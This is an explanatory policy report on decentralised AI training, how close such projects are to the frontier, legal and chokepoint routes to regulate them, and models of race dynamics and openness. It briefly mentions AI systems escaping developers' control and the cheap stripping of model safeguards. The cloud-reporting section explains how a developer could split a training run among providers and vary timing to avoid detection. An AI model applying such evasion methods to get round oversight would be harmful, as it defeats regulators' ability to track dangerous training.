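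Training normally takes place in one data centre because the chips have to communicate constantly. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that several times a second, each chip processes some text, makes a small improvement to the model's weights and shares it with the others. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

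Decentralised projects get around the problem by exchanging updates less often and making them much smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how Covenant AI's project did it:

1. Every participant downloads the same copy of the model and a share of the training text.
2. Each one trains its copy alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. It works out how far its weights have moved and compresses the result. From every 4,096 numbers it sends only the 64 largest changes. Each takes 14 bits, 2 for a rounded value and 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32. The update shrinks by a factor of 64 × 32/14, or about 146. The participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update.
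4. A program called a validator tests whether the updates improve the model and picks up to 20 of them. If an update helps more on random text than on the text its sender was supposed to use, the validator marks it down, because the sender may have copied someone else's work.
5. Every participant downloads the chosen updates, averages them and applies the average to its own copy. All the copies are then identical again, and the next round begins.

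The exchange took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent roughly 94 per cent of their time training. Anyone could take part without permission, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few hobbyists own. Pluralis, another start-up, splits the model so that each machine holds only a piece. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of chips, some in gaming computers.

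Spreading the work across separate groups of machines takes more compute. Epoch AI reports that with one common method, going from one group to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

### How close these projects are to the frontier

The table compares the best-documented projects with a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, a level the largest frontier runs have probably passed. The estimates multiply the number of parameters in use at one time by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six, a common rule of thumb.

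| Model | Who supplied the computers | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | Approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | Approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | Anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
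| Marin (Open Athena, due to finish pre-training in December 2026) | A charitable foundation | 535 billion, 23 billion in use | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5% |

The largest of these runs had a rich donor, and those that relied on crowds were smaller. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B in total, but only about 17 in an average round. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that the project used about 160 chips at once, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant AI's record and says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. Its press release omits the number of training tokens, so the compute is impossible to estimate.

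On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2, which came out in July 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4, released that March. Covenant-72B was therefore at least three years behind the frontier when it was finished in March 2026. It also benefited surprisingly little from the progress made in between. Training Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ calculations, and training Covenant-72B took a little over half as many. If training efficiency had improved threefold a year for this project, as the more cautious estimates suggest it did for the field, a twentieth of Llama 2's calculations would have been enough. Covenant AI mainly wanted to prove that the method worked, and a project aimed at quality might do better. Nous Research made that change after its own large run. *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the company's shift as a move "from provability to performance".

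The technical obstacles to decentralized training look surmountable. Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in the technology, claims in *Decentralized Training Looms* that there is "no core technical blocker". Epoch AI, which has no such interest, also thinks frontier-sized runs are feasible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, is more cautious. It reports promising results mainly for models of a few billion parameters, and says that delays between distant machines still cause problems.

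Finding enough chips is the harder part. The compute in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that they would draw level in about five and a half years if both trends lasted, but it doubts that they will and doesn't expect decentralised networks to reach the frontier this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on home computers and at its peak capacity could supply about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10²⁷. An opinion piece in Fair Observer calls decentralised networks a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China, which may be true of the growth in compute.

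Decentralised projects could reach today's level much sooner. If the computation used in their training runs grows 20-fold a year, a run would pass 10²⁶ calculations less than two years after Covenant-72B. These projects are therefore unlikely to undermine a pause by overtaking the leaders, but in a few years they might train and publish a model that today's leaders would have withheld.

For now, a community that wants a strong model does better to adapt one that a company has released. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using more than 800 groups of machines to further train an open-weights model from Alibaba. This kind of training suits scattered computers because each can work through problems separately and send back only its results. However, Kryś and colleagues cite a later test in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than Alibaba's model. As long as communities depend on released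 models, an agreement that binds the companies releasing them also limits what the communities can build.

### Routes that need no signature

The table lists six ways to reach developers without their consent. Four work through a chokepoint, which is a scarce input or service with so few suppliers that controlling it affects many developers at once.

| Route | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Who has to agree |
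|---|---|---|---|
| National laws that a treaty requires | Everyone in a member state | People in states that stay out or don't enforce the law | The United States and China for developers within a year of the frontier; many more states for a crowd |
| Legal duties on release | Identifiable developers that supply a particular market | Anonymous publishers and models below the threshold | One legislature |
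| Hosting platforms | Anyone who wants an easy public download | People who share files directly | A few companies |
| Cloud providers | Developers that rent chips | Developers that own chips or split their work between providers | Five companies for about 70 per cent of compute |
| Chip makers | Buyers of new advanced chips | Owners of existing, smuggled or gaming chips | A few suppliers and their governments |
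| Treaty limits on compute | Large training runs in member states | Small machines in many places | The United States, China and the main chip-making states |

### Governments that answer for private people

Under international law, a government is not normally responsible for what private people do on their own initiative. If the United States promised only that its government would not train a dangerous model, OpenAI would remain free to train one. A treaty therefore has to require each member to control the people under its authority.

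The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches companies and individuals through national laws. Each of its 193 members must make it a crime for anyone on its territory, or any of its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids governments to do. National laws also require chemical companies, which never signed the convention, to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. An AI treaty on the same model would cover unwilling companies and individual volunteers as soon as their governments joined.

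The convention also shows the weakness of this route, since many members were slow to pass complete laws. The problem would be worse for a decentralised project, whose contributors might live in dozens of countries. If government bans had made half of Covenant-72B's participants drop out, others could have replaced them. Prosecuting volunteers would also be difficult, because someone who lends a computer to a project may not know how capable the final model will be. The organisers and the people who publish the weights are easier to identify and more responsible for the outcome.

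The United Nations Security Council can sometimes bind governments that refuse to join an agreement. In April 2004, soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, it adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties, to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its permanent members, which are the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Such a resolution looks unlikely soon because Donald Trump opposes "globalist" regulation of AI.

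### Duties on release

Governments have acknowledged that restricting the release of powerful open-weights models would be one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang finds that they have no clear procedure for doing it. Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose information.

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone, including a single person, who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with basic information about its design and use, don't have to prepare the usual technical documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the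 risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

Covenant-72B and Marin's model both fall below that level. A community project that adapted a more powerful model usually would too, because the European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new supplier only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts the makers of nearly all the 100,000 models derived from Qwen, but also anyone who strips out a model's safeguards, which takes far less compute. The Centre for Future Generations warns of a two-tier system in which regulators examine closed models rigorously while equally capable open ones get little oversight.

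In the United States, the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would cover any "entity" that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and operates in American or foreign commerce. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

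- Every frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when it releases the model, and report serious safety incidents.
- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year.
- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to check whether its safeguards are adequate.

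Under the bill, changes such as releasing a model's weights can require a new risk assessment. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the American government the procedure that Zhang finds missing, but only for models above the threshold whose weights people had not yet downloaded.

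The bill would easily reach an unwilling American company. It would probably also cover a Chinese company that supplied American customers, although the United States would struggle to enforce an order to stop training in Beijing. The bill would be harder to apply if 500 strangers trained a model together, because it isn't obvious which of them, if any, would count as the entity that trained it.

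Critics of such laws fear that small developers will bear costs that only large companies can afford. The bill's supporters reply that its thresholds prevent this. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin says it covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, not start-ups. This answers the cost complaint well, since none of the open projects in the earlier table comes close to the threshold. But a law that exempts developers because they are small will also miss any small developer that becomes dangerous. Another American bill goes further and exempts fully open-source models from its disclosure rules regardless of the developer's size, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026).

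The Centre for Future Generations would instead base how openly a developer may release a model on the evidence that it is safe. A hobbyist could publish a weak model freely, but a capable model would need tests against specific threats, no matter who made it. Public institutes could run those tests for developers who could not afford them. That would ease the burden on small developers without exempting dangerous models, but governments would first have to agree on the tests.

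### Platforms, cloud companies and chips

A hosting platform can remove a model or refuse to accept it, even if nobody knows who made it. Most developers publish on Hugging Face, and Alibaba runs ModelScope, a large Chinese alternative, so a rule that both followed would cover most public releases. But removal works poorly once people have copies. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had leaked the weights through a file-sharing network, and copies kept spreading despite Meta's takedown requests.

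Platforms can do more before publication, for example by holding a capable model until someone has tested it. Removing a model after publication still has some value. Volunteers can easily share a 15-gigabyte file, but K3's 1.56 terabytes are much more awkward to share without a professional host. Anyone who wants to serve a large model to thousands of users also needs the chips to run it. Kryś and colleagues point out that this hardware is usually in large data centres, where a government can intervene.

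Cloud companies could check who their customers are and report large training runs, but a developer could avoid being reported by dividing a run among several providers. Suppose providers must report any run above 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that needs 2 × 10²⁶ could rent from four providers, each of which would see only 5 × 10²⁵. The methods that let volunteers train a model together make this division easier, because the four sites no longer have to communicate constantly. INTELLECT-1's contributors, for example, exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect such a scheme from the amount of data passing between sites, but only if the providers shared information, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern.

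The supply of new chips is even more concentrated, so a few governments can limit what everyone else buys. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover the equipment that connects chips within a site, because decentralised training reduces the need for fast connections between sites but not within them. However, nobody can easily recall chips already in use, and Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025. Developers can also get around the controls through smuggling, and through offshore use if the White House is right that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

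### Treaties that limit compute

Several draft treaties would combine these routes by having governments cap the compute used in training runs and track the chips. All of them would have allowed the training of Covenant-72B, which stayed below the lowest cap of 10²⁴ calculations. Marin's run would exceed that cap, even though it uses only a fortieth of the compute of a large frontier run.

The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted would also regulate any group of chips with the power of 16 H100s. A B200 does a little over twice as many calculations per second as an H100, so each Covenant-72B participant, with eight B200s, would have been just over the limit. A participant with four would have been well under it, and gaming computers are far below it. If a network as large as Folding@home trained a model for 100 days, it could exceed the lowest cap 20 times over, even if no participant had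 enough chips to be regulated. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's capacity doesn't translate directly to AI, which needs a different kind of computing. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that decentralised projects limit what regulation can achieve if enforcement relies on large data centres.

But such a network would be hard to hide. A project that recruits thousands of strangers has to advertise, and inspectors can join it like anyone else. Lidin and colleagues counted their own participants from the public records of the Bittensor network. They also stored every update with Cloudflare, an American company that a court could order to stop hosting them. A project could replace Cloudflare with direct connections between participants, but this would make exchanging updates slower or more complicated. A secret network of people who trusted one another would avoid inspectors, but it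 would probably be much smaller.

Efficiency gains currently threaten these limits more than the number of developers does, because a treaty body would have to keep lowering its cap as efficiency improved. The FRONTIER Act would require regulators to take efficiency into account, but it would let them only raise the compute threshold, not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law each time the threshold became too high. Lower limits would also cover more harmless projects, bringing back the burden on small developers.

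Kryś and colleagues reply that compute will still matter, because companies with huge numbers of chips can also adopt any technique that improves decentralised training, and will probably keep their lead. This is reassuring for an agreement on the pace of development, but less so for one on withholding dangerous models, where limits on compute mostly provide time to prepare defences.

### Who would hold the controls

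Every chokepoint gives power to whoever controls it. A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a rival's product or a critic's project, and a platform can remove a model without a trial. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralised AI appeals to many people for this reason. Collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few companies. They could also be trained on private data, such as medical or vehicle records, that the owners would not give to a company.

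Legal limits can reduce the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the commerce secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to a court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. People have no similar protection when a hosting platform removes their model on its own initiative, which is a reason for platforms to follow published rules and allow appeals.

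The problem is harder between countries. The United States can restrict chips with the help of a few allies, and together they resemble a k-group, which can act without waiting for others to join. But a country that loses access to chips has no court to appeal to, and China already sees American controls as an attempt to hold it back. A treaty could give members a joint say over the limits and guarantee chips to those that comply, much as the Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with payments. The United States would then have to share control that it now exercises largely alone.

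## Could wider diffusion make cooperation easier?

Some writers think that diffusion, or the threat of it, could help developers and governments cooperate. One reason is that a government gives up little by sharing control of chips if it expects its lead in AI to last only a few months, and a company in the same position gives up little by slowing down.

### A prize that does not last

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that the United States and China are in a race. They argue that AI has no finish line like the space race's Moon landing, because developers can keep overtaking one another indefinitely. A country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson want politicians who talk about winning to say so if that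 is what they mean.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's progress often speeds up its rivals. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to take the lead. Rivals including DeepSeek later learned from OpenAI's o1 that reasoning models worked. Customers switch easily between models, and many care about cost and speed as well as ability. Arbel and Tokson therefore think an American lead is worth having, but is the same kind of advantage as a lead in any other competitive industry. They think governments that stopped seeing AI development as a race with a finish line could consider shared safety standards, measured pacing and agreements on military AI.

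Gan's race model shows roughly how much a smaller prize would matter. With three racing labs, each lab's hurdle for accepting another month of delay is 8.3 per cent. If a head start raised a lab's chance of winning by half as much, the hurdle would fall to 4.5 per cent. Gan calculates that the labs would then spend 8 per cent of their compute on capability research instead of 50 per cent, and that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value has almost the same effect.

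But the diffusion that makes a head start less valuable also adds labs. If a head start keeps only half its value, the hurdle under the same formula is 7.8 per cent for six labs and 8.5 per cent for seven. Four extra labs would therefore cancel the benefit of making a head start less valuable, even if they added no danger themselves.

Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. A few producers have stayed ahead in these fields for decades because they have costly factories and know-how that is hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson also accept that a self-improving AI might turn a small lead into a large one, but they doubt that such a lead would last, because improvements usually get harder to find, and chips and electricity would limit how fast the AI could improve. A rival whose AI began improving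 itself a little later could then catch up.

That exception matters because self-improving AI was the main fear behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. A developer also doesn't have to be sure that a lead would last to have a reason to race for it. If a temporary lead is worth 10 and a permanent one 1,000, a 5 per cent chance of permanence raises the expected value from 10 to about 60.

### Less to win and less room to pause

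In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if AI developers published their code, algorithms and ideas as soon as they could. He argues that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed ahead of safety, and should find it easier to cooperate. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, which removes one of the fears that drive people to race.

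This works only if rivals believe that the sharing will continue once AI becomes very powerful. A developer might prefer to share now, while it has little to lose, and stop later. Bostrom points out that rivals cannot treat a developer's openness as a commitment if the developer can reverse it. Alibaba's return to withholding the weights of its flagship model shows how easily a developer can stop sharing.

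Openness also shrinks leads, which makes it harder for a leader to pause. Suppose a nearly finished AI needs six more months of safety work. A developer a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but one three months ahead would lose its lead, possibly to someone who skips the work. Similarly, only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept a safety method that makes its AI slower or less capable. Bostrom adds that a larger pool of competitors is more likely to include a team willing to go ahead without safeguards.

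A joint pause would avoid this problem, since nobody loses ground while everyone waits. Developers with narrow leads therefore have more reason to want an agreement than developers with wide ones, who can pause by themselves. But when leads are narrow, the agreement has to cover more developers, because more of them are close enough to overtake the leader during the pause.

Developers can also share the benefits of AI without publishing their code. Bostrom suggests they could own shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to develop advanced AI only for the common good. These measures would give each developer a stake in its rivals' success without helping anyone else catch up.

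### If every lab published at once

Gan makes the boldest claim for openness, proving that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

In his racing model, each lab works from its own findings. Here they all work from the same published findings, so progress depends on z, the average share of compute that they devote to capability research. They all reach the end of the race at the same time, T(z), and face the same cumulative hazard, H(z). Each lab's expected payoff is

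e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the second discounts later rewards. The last is the value of the lab's own business, B, plus an equal chance, 1/N, of winning the prize, Π. Doing more research doesn't change that chance, because it advances the lab's rivals as much as the lab itself.

Suppose one lab slightly increases its research. Since z is an average over N labs, it rises by only 1/N of the increase. The proportional change in the lab's payoff, per unit of extra research, is

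(1/N) × (−H′(z) + rτ(z))

where H′(z) is the hazard added by faster research and τ(z) is the number of months saved, both per unit of z. The factor 1/N multiplies the cost and the benefit alike, so it makes no difference to where they balance. The lab stops adding research when H′(z)/τ(z) equals r. This ratio is the value of a month, V, so the lab's hurdle is r, exactly as under a common rule. In an ordinary race, the factor applies only to the hazard.

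With Gan's inputs, the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 0.25 per cent a month, and capability research falls from 50 to 0.06 per cent of compute. If the labs kept their findings private but a lottery decided who won the prize, they would devote 0.33 per cent of compute to capability research, because each would still ignore most of the hazard it caused. The probability of catastrophe would be 12 per cent with the lottery and 6 per cent with full openness.

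The threshold r doesn't depend on the number of labs, N, so under these conditions fifty labs would slow down as readily as two. This is the strongest theoretical case that diffusion need not harm cooperation.

### What real releases leave out

Gan describes three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal.

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes its findings late has a head start until it does. At Gan's value for the importance of arriving early, a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.6. One of three labs would then have a 44 per cent chance of winning instead of 33.
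- **Private research.** A lab can publish some findings and keep the best. Anything it keeps gives it a private reason to speed up again. Even an open-weights release like Kimi K3 can leave out the methods for building the next model.
- **Foreign rivals.** A foreign lab can read everything the others publish and publish nothing, so it has their findings as well as its own. Gan leaves this possibility out of the model. He notes that labs that published only within one country would have to limit foreign access.

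Spies could defeat such a limit. Immediate publication would also be a big change for the leading companies.

Even if labs published everything, some would still have more chips than others. Bostrom observes that if everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from compute and data. A lab with 16 times as much compute as its rivals could apply a shared finding sooner, so it could still get ahead.

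Gan's result also doesn't explain why a lab would publish. Each lab would do best if the others published everything while it kept its own findings secret, so the labs would need an agreement to publish instead of one to slow down. Compliance might be even harder to check, because an inspector can detect a large training run more easily than an idea that nobody has written up. Gan treats the result as a benchmark and says that transparency does not enforce itself.

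The model covers the danger from AI systems that escape their developers' control, but not from people who use published findings to build weapons or attack computer networks. If such misuse is the greater danger, openness could make the world less safe even if it slows the labs.

A rule requiring openness might also slow research by reducing investment in it. Bostrom explains that a company earns less from a discovery that its competitors can use freely. Companies would still have some incentive to invest, because copying takes time and a company may own something that the discovery makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore still profits from its own deposits even if others copy the method. Bostrom could not tell whether a general rule would speed up AI research or slow it down, but he thought that one developer's decision to be more open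 would probably speed it up. So openness by a few developers, which is all that exists today, may have the opposite effect to the one Gan proves for openness by all.

### Why two is the worst number

Realist scholars of international relations argue that states worry about relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more, because the rival could use the difference against it. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that this concern can prevent cooperation between two states, but shows that it matters much less when more states are involved.

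A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each of n states cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. Two of them consider a deal that gives one a gain of g, the other a gain of h and everyone else nothing. The first state accepts if

g > h/(n − 1)

and the second accepts if h > g/(n − 1). With two states, each would have to gain more than the other, which is impossible, so they can never agree. With three states, they can agree as long as neither gains more than twice as much as the other. With ten states, one can gain almost nine times as much.

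Cooperation is hardest when there are only two states, because any gain one makes on the other is the other's loss. With more states, both partners move ahead of those outside the deal, and a state that refuses may see its partner make the same deal with someone else.

The realist Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, in an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). The calculation above assumes that a state worries equally about all the others, which is open to doubt. Suppose the United States gains 10 from a deal and China gains 12. In a world of ten equally important states, the United States accepts easily. But if China accounts for 90 per cent of the United States' concern, the United States compares its own 10 with 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and refuses. Eight minor states therefore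 do little to ease cooperation between two rivals that care mainly about each other.

So far, diffusion has done little to move governments out of this worst case, because all eleven developers within a year of the frontier in August 2026 were American or Chinese. Diffusion could help if it produced several more states that Washington and Beijing took as seriously as each other. The argument already partly applies to companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic share safety findings and Anthropic benefits more, OpenAI still improves its position against Google, Meta and xAI.

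The calculation also assumes that only the two partners benefit, whereas a pause would reduce the danger for everyone. Suppose a pause by two leaders benefits every state by 10, but each leader loses 4 by pausing, for a net gain of 6. If the leaders are the only two states, neither falls behind. With one outsider, each leader ends up 2 below the average of the others, and with eight outsiders about 3.6 below. Adding outsiders therefore makes a pause less attractive to a state that cares about relative gains, so Snidal's argument is much stronger support for deals whose benefits stay with the members than for pacing.

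### Cooperating against further spread

Those in the lead may also cooperate because they fear losing their position to newcomers. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as collusion between the superpowers.

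The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but each new nuclear power threatened the dominance of both. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them and barred all other members from having them. Ten years later, Soviet officials warned the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test, and Western governments pressed South Africa to call it off.

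Such cooperation aims to prevent further diffusion. The threat of further spread gives the leaders a reason to work together, but once a capability has spread, they have much less to protect. Such cooperation also disadvantages those they keep out. India, for example, refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons.

The superpowers also didn't restrain themselves while they cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The world's stock of nuclear warheads, most of them American or Soviet, kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000. Leading AI developers could similarly work together to keep others from catching up while racing each other as hard as before.

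The American companies that share information about distillation are cooperating in this way, and so are the United States and its eight partners in protecting AI supply chains. The main outsiders in both cases are Chinese, so the cooperation excludes China, one of the two states that a long pause would need.

A closer parallel to the nuclear case would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous models from criminals and other states. Each government already restricts some exports of AI technology, or has proposed to. But China has more to lose from such an agreement because its open models give it influence abroad. To agree, it would probably have to value its lead over the rest of the world more than that influence.

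Most countries without nuclear weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it offered them help with civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add that these countries knew they were far behind, so a race would have been futile. They cite Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but were unwilling to risk a race. An AI developer four to six months behind the frontier has much less reason to accept staying behind permanently.

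### When rivals know they are close

Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how states behave when they learn each other's capabilities. Their model resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues, except that the racers are two states building a dangerous military technology and luck can let the weaker one win. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance levels (capability minus safety), the chance that the first state wins is

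e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how much performance affects who wins the race. At 0, both states are equally likely to win. At 6, a state has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it leads by 0.1, which is a tenth of what it would gain by dropping all its precautions. At very high values, the better performer almost always wins.

Learning about a rival's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because cutting safety would probably not change the result. States that discover they are close cut safety drastically, because a small gain in performance could decide the race. In less decisive races the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does. In highly decisive races, secrecy can be safer. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens when m, the measure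 of decisiveness, is 6.

A wide gap in capabilities between rivals has a calming effect, and diffusion makes such gaps rarer. In the paper's simulation, if capabilities are public, the race is most dangerous when the two states are exactly equal.

The danger also grows if the loser, and not only the winner, can cause a disaster. Part of the benefit of each state's precautions then goes to a careless rival, so each state takes fewer. For example, suppose that neither state knows its own capability and that each thinks a rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster (enmity of 0.9). If both states affect safety equally, they take only 55 per cent of the precautions they would take if only the winner's precautions affected safety, assuming they were not already taking full precautions. This resembles a crowded AI field, in which a developer that loses the race can still have an accident.

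Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two Cold War races. The United States let its satellite programme fall behind schedule until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried, and one launch failed in December before another succeeded in January. Secrecy did more harm in the missile race, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union had four.

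These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because the races differed in many other ways. Unlike a disaster in the model, a failed satellite launch also didn't endanger both countries. The claim that close rivals cut safety further is therefore based mainly on theory.

It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology builds on an existing one, as each AI model does on the last. Arbel and Tokson point out that the leading labs change places on leaderboards every month, which suggests that a small lead gives little lasting advantage. This uncertainty could shrink quickly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better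 idea of what a bomb required, and the United States greatly increased its spending. AI developers might respond in the same way if the route to self-improving AI became clear.

A narrower gap may still be safer between bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Eoghan Stafford and others, which found that a wide gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A follower that cannot bear to lose may gamble if it has no other way to win. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), when rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. In those cases, diffusion gives the follower a reason to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

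### Whether the lead or the stakes shrink faster

The smaller-prize argument and the fear of close rivals can both be right, because diffusion reduces both what a developer loses by coming second and how far ahead the leader is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Enmity is what a developer loses by coming second, and it falls if the loser soon gets the same technology or shares in its benefits. The table gives some invented cases.

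| Case | Lead | Cost of losing | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before diffusion | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both fall by half | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The cost of losing falls further | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| The lead falls further | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Diffusion makes the leader more careful only if it reduces the harm from losing by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Developers and governments act on how harmful they think losing would be, so their beliefs matter as much as the facts. Many American politicians think losing would be very harmful. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Arbel and Tokson fear that such talk creates the race it describes, since each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response.

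Diffusion could make a pause easier to agree on if followers stay four to seven months behind and governments come to believe that losing the race would do them little harm. But if followers catch up while governments still believe the winner will dominate the world, diffusion will probably make the race more dangerous.

### Releases that one developer can make alone

Most of these arguments concern developers that might slow down or make a deal. They are weaker when the aim is to withhold dangerous models, because a single developer can publish the weights without anyone's agreement. Smaller rewards may even encourage it to publish, since a developer that cannot earn much by keeping its model private loses less by releasing it and may gain users.

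Bostrom worries about technologies that are easy to attack with and hard to defend against. If biotechnology became one of them, someone in a world with many independent actors would eventually release a destructive organism, whether by accident, in a war or in a blackmail attempt. The more actors had the technology, the harder such a release would be to avoid.

Suppose that diffusion makes developers more careful and halves each one's yearly chance of publishing a dangerous model, from 10 to 5 per cent. If the number of developers able to publish one doubles from four to eight, the yearly chance that at least one does so stays at about 34 per cent. If the number triples to twelve, the chance rises to 46 per cent.
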